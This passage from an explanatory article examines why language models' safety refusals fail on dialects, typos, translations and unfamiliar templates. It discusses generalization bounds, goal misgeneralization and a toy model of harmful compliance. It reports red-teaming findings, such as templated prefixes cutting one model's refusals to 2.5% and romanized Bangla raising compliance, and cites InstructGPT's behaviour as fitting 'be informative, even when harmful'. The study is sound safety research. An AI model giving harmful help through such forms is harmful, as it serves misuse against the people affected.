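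Their main theorem builds in the same assumption. For inputs inside X_align it gives

P_align(y | x) = P_pre(y | x) × e^(a(x, y) − γD(x, y)) / Z(x)

and for all other inputs

P_align(y | x) = P_pre(y | x) × e^(−γD(x, y))

P_pre and P_align are the probabilities of reply y to input x before and after alignment. The term a is alignment's push toward safe replies, D is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, γ is the weight of that penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula for other inputs leaves out a, which assumes the conclusion. It also leaves out Z, so its probabilities can add up to one only if the penalty is zero for every reply the pretrained model might give, which would make the aligned model identical to the pretrained one.

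Real models don't behave like that. Miao and colleagues sharply reduced harmful compliance in Korean without any Korean examples in their training data. Applying the theorem to dialects is also a problem, because its main example of X_align is text in the dialogue format that chatbots use. A chatbot puts every message into that format, including one in Moroccan Arabic or one full of typos, so the theorem, read literally, counts these messages as covered.

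A weaker claim remains, that missing examples make it possible for refusal to fail but do not guarantee that it will. Whether it fails depends on how the model generalizes from the examples it has.

### A limit on how far errors can grow

A well-known bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues makes that dependence more precise. It covers a classifier h that learns from one distribution, the source S, and then has to work on another, the target T:

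ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here h could be a model's decision whether to refuse, S the requests in its safety training, and T requests in a dialect. ε_S and ε_T are the error rates of h on S and T. Two classifiers of the kind under study may disagree at different rates on S and T, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. λ is the lowest sum of the error rates on S and T that a single classifier of that kind can reach.

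To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error on the source and target. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, because λ is ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

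Suppose the refusal decision is wrong for 3% of standard requests, ½d is 12% and λ is 2%. The error rate for dialect requests is then at most 17%, but it could still be 3%. The bound therefore can't show that refusal fails when requests take a new form.

The distance d depends on what the classifiers can detect. If a model turns a dialect sentence and its standard version into nearly the same internal activations, classifiers that use those activations will treat the two alike, and d will be small even if the sentences share few words. Refusal could then carry over to the dialect without any dialect examples. This may be what happened in Miao and colleagues' experiment, where several languages shared links between refusal neurons. In Kabir and colleagues' small Bangla classifier, little carried over between scripts, as we would expect if d was large. λ is also larger for a language the model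 barely understands, because the activations no longer contain enough information to separate harmful from harmless requests.

The same reasoning applies to comprehension if we score each reading of a request as right or wrong and treat the pretraining text as the source. A dialect can be close to the pretraining text but far from the safety examples, so the limit on refusal errors can be much looser than the limit on comprehension errors.

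Harmful compliance can rise and fall even when every kind of error only grows. In the formula A = I × (1 − r) × q, let s be the chance that the model misunderstands a request, and suppose it is also the chance that the model fails to refuse one it understands and the chance that its answer is useless. Then

A = s(1 − s)²

Suppose a model independently fails to read a harmful request, fails to refuse it and fails to answer it competently, each with probability s. It gives harmful help only when it reads the request, doesn't refuse and can answer. Harmful compliance is then 8.1% when s is 0.1, peaks at 14.8% when s is one third, and falls to 3.2% when s is 0.8. The peak occurs even though refusal and comprehension lose the same number of percentage points. Harmful compliance rises as long as the chance of failing to refuse grows by a larger proportion than the chance of both reading and answering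 shrinks.

### Words and sentence patterns

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests the surface-cue explanation in detail. It examines syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If geography questions usually follow one template, a model may learn to treat the template itself as a sign of geography.

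To test whether this can happen, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence template, worded so vaguely that little besides the template indicated the kind of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 94% of facts in their usual template but only 40% in a template belonging to another kind of fact. It still scored 93% when antonyms replaced key words in the usual template, which changed the sentence's meaning. Smaller models had similar drops, so size did not solve the problem.

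However, the template alone was not enough. In the experiment, random words in the right template lowered the largest model's accuracy to 13%, although in the paper's opening example a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because its template matches that of "Where is Paris located?"

The evidence from ordinary training is weaker. On a test of sentiment in tweets with some words replaced by synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar templates and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But the researchers couldn't see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. Templates that were hard for GPT-4o for any reason therefore ended up in the unfamiliar group, so that group was likely to score lower. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative, and they tested no reasoning models.

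OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. The researchers then added text to these requests in a template from another part of the training data, either reasoning or mathematics exercises, and varied the wording of that text. The table shows refusal rates when the added text came before the request.

| Wording of the added text | Reasoning template | Mathematics template |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 48.1% |
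| Synonyms | 35.7% | 25.1% |
| Antonyms | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 21.5% | 44.9% |
| Paraphrase, different template | 34.9% | 54.5% |

Syntax is a poor explanation for the fall to 2.5%. The synonym version kept the same template and nearly the same meaning, but it lowered refusal by only about four points, no more than the paraphrase did. The model more likely reacted to the exact words, which it may have seen in training followed by a helpful answer. When mathematics text followed the request, refusals rose in all five versions. The paper lists two of these increases, of 8.2 and 25.3 points, as its largest decreases. The test counted only refusals, so it doesn't show how many of the other replies were harmful.

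There is better support for the idea that refusal depends on individual words. Refusal weakened when Zhang and colleagues replaced one influential word with a synonym and when Zhou and colleagues translated the harmful content. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen3.5-27B complied with harmful requests as rarely in translation as in English. A model that relied only on English words would fail to refuse most translated harmful requests.

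### Losing an ability or following the wrong rule

A model that answers a harmful request with nonsense has failed in a different way from one that answers with good instructions. Research on game-playing agents has names for the two failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization* because the agent kept its abilities in a new setting but used them for the wrong goal. If the agent had got stuck or fallen, that would have been *capability misgeneralization*.

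Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any system that learns. They added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little tuning or a change of prompt. Their definition requires only that the system's behaviour is consistent with a goal, not that the system wants anything. One of their examples is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Its developers intended it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but on some questions its behaviour fitted the goal "be informative, even when harmful".

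Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that a system that understands the world better will make fewer incompetent mistakes, but if it has the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more effectively. Similarly, a language model that understands Zulu better should give fewer off-topic replies in Zulu, but it could also give competent, harmful replies more often.

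Researchers can test the condition about capability by taking a form of writing in which a model gives harmful help, changing the model's instructions, and seeing whether it can then refuse. Atil and colleagues did roughly this when they told models to check their own replies. In Bengali, the instruction eliminated GPT-4o's unsafe replies. The model had apparently been able to avoid them all along, which fits goal misgeneralization, but it may simply have refused more of everything. Llama 3.1 8B did no better with the instruction, so the test gives no sign that it was able to avoid unsafe replies.

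The line between the two failures is less clear in language models than in games. Langosco and colleagues note that goals and capabilities are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning. A model that can write instructions in romanized Bangla but doesn't notice that they are dangerous has kept one ability and lost another. Its activations could help tell the two failures apart, since models represent harm and refusal separately. If the harm signal is strong and the model still gives harmful help, that would point to a wrong rule, while a missing harm signal would point to a lost ability.

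The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests that look like these examples" give the same answers on safety data in standard English. Training on that data can therefore produce the narrower rule as well as the broader one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an artificial case of this kind by training a small Gemma model to switch at random between two behaviours. One answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the opposite. The questions under both labels were identical. Further training that rewarded correct answers on A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B from 40% to zero. This training had only selected the behaviour that earned the reward, and the model had not lost its ability to answer.

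In their mathematical analysis, Barzdukas and colleagues find that when two behaviours earn equal reward in training, the one that starts out more common gains on the other. If that holds for safety training, whether refusal extends to a dialect could depend on which rule the model already favoured after pretraining. They warn that their construction may not resemble natural failures. It shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it explains any of the results on dialects or typos.

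More varied training can rule out the narrower rule, but it is hard to predict how much variety is needed. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their coin-collecting agent by placing the coin at random positions in just 2% of training levels. But an agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training. A few hundred safety examples in dialect might therefore be plenty or far too few.

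### Results that fit several explanations

Much of the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. Qwen 3.8's failures rose by one to two points in Arabic dialects. Its safety training may have lacked those dialects, familiar trigger words may have disappeared, or the model may have learned too narrow a rule. SalamahBench did not test comprehension, so its results also can't rule out that the model missed some of the harm.

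The benefit of adding safety examples is just as ambiguous, because examples in Singlish could help in three ways. They fill a gap in coverage, teach the model new trigger words, and contradict a rule that limits safe behavior to standard English. The synonym experiments fit the surface-cue explanation best, but a gap in coverage could also explain them, since harmful requests in unusual wording are rarer in safety data.

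Even when a study directly finds that refusal weakens before comprehension, there is more than one possible cause. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* mentions limited coverage but also suggests that safety decisions may depend on finer distinctions than understanding does. A reader of a blurred page can often make out the topic but miss the one word that makes the text alarming. If refusal is less robust for that reason, more safety examples would help only partly. In the same study, scores for understanding and awareness of harm predicted which of 2,688 replies gave harmful help, with an accuracy of 0.961 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This doesn't identify the cause, because a judge model produced the scores from the replies themselves.

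A few results favor some explanations over others. Refusals improved in languages left out of training, which is hard to reconcile with a strict coverage explanation. Limited capability can't easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash complied three times as often when the harmful content was in Spanish, a language it reads well. Only reliance on surface cues readily explains why a single irrelevant word made models refuse harmless prompts.

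### Replies to very unfamiliar inputs

All four explanations are vague about what a model does when it understands almost nothing. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a regular pattern in simpler networks. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs moved toward one constant answer, the one that would do best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

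f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct outputs in the training data, and L measures how wrong the answer f is for each of them. For a network that sorts images into ten equally common classes, the constant answer gives every class a 10% probability.

The proposed mechanism is that a network's weights respond mainly to patterns from training. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are fixed numbers the network adds regardless of the input. The effect appeared across eight datasets, but only one contained text, and it did not appear for some inputs, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

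The constant answer can be safe or risky, depending on the training objective. In one experiment, a network earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for declining to answer. A network that predicted the reward for each option declined more often as the images became noisier, because giving every image the same label loses 3.5 points on average. A standard classifier kept guessing because it had never learned to decline.

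A language model's default response to unfamiliar inputs seems to come from a narrower set of examples, the unfamiliar ones in its fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When the model was trained on correct answers to questions it couldn't answer, it learned to guess on new questions that were too hard for it. When the training answer to those questions was "I don't know" instead, it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Spreading the same number of "I don't know" answers randomly over easy and hard questions did not have this effect.

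Rewards similarly affected how the model handled unfamiliar questions. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining scored 0, guessing improved the expected score only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right, and it learned to decline unfamiliar questions. When declining also lost 3 points, it guessed. By analogy, a developer who heavily penalizes needless refusals may teach a model to attempt an answer when it can't understand the request.

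We have no reason to expect all language models to share one default response to messages they can't read. A model should refuse by default if post-training paired unreadable messages with refusals, and produce vague text if it paired them with requests for clarification or general remarks. Since most post-training examples are helpful answers, some models may default to something that looks like compliance. Earlier results may include examples of all three. SALMoNN seemed to refuse much of what it couldn't follow, GPT-4 often named the language of Hmong text or translated it, and Qwen2.5 14B reportedly complied with nearly all harmful requests in Tajik. These predictions extrapolate from the work of Kang, Wallace and colleagues, who tested readable questions about obscure facts and included no harmful requests.

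Whatever a model's default response is, in most cases it can't give useful help with a harmful request, because an answer that hardly depends on the request can't contain the specific instructions requested.

### What happens as models learn to read more

If comprehension spreads to new forms faster than refusal does, forms that are now too obscure to produce harmful help will become usable. A simple model makes this precise. Let s be the distance from standard text, a the distance over which refusal carries, and b the distance over which comprehension carries, and assume that every answer is usable:

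A(s) = (1 − e^(−s/a)) × e^(−s/b)

The expression in brackets is the share of understood requests that get past refusal, which starts at zero and grows with distance. The last factor is comprehension, which starts at one and shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

s* = a ln(1 + b/a)

and the height of the peak depends only on the ratio b/a. The values of a and b in the table are invented.

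| Refusal carries (a) | Comprehension carries (b) | Distance of the peak | Harmful compliance at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.4 | 12.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.6 | 6.7% |
| 40 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5% |

If comprehension extends twice as far from familiar language but refusal does not, the peak in vulnerability moves toward less familiar forms and nearly doubles in height. If refusal also extends twice as far, the peak still moves but is no higher than before. If refusal improves even more than that, the peak shrinks. In this model, better comprehension always moves the most vulnerable region toward less familiar forms, but the region becomes more dangerous only if refusal improves less than comprehension.

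Results for several recent models suggest that refusal has kept pace with comprehension in major and medium-sized languages. GPT-5.1, which reads Urdu and Telugu well, was no easier to misuse in them than in English, and GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in ten African languages as in English. If refusal kept pace because the developers added safety examples in these languages, it may still lag in languages they have not thought of.

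For other forms of input, refusal seems to lag behind comprehension. In Kabir and colleagues' tests, romanized Bangla raised harmful compliance only in the models that could read it. If the two models that could not read it learned to do so without further safety training, we would expect their harmful compliance to rise too.

Low failure rates in well-known languages are a weak test of the prediction, because a model should be vulnerable in forms of language it has only recently learned to read. A better test would compare successive versions of one model. Testers could find dialects, scripts and mixtures in which the older version fails ordinary questions and the newer one answers them, then measure harmful compliance in those forms. If the newer version refuses as reliably there as in standard English, refusal is keeping up with comprehension.
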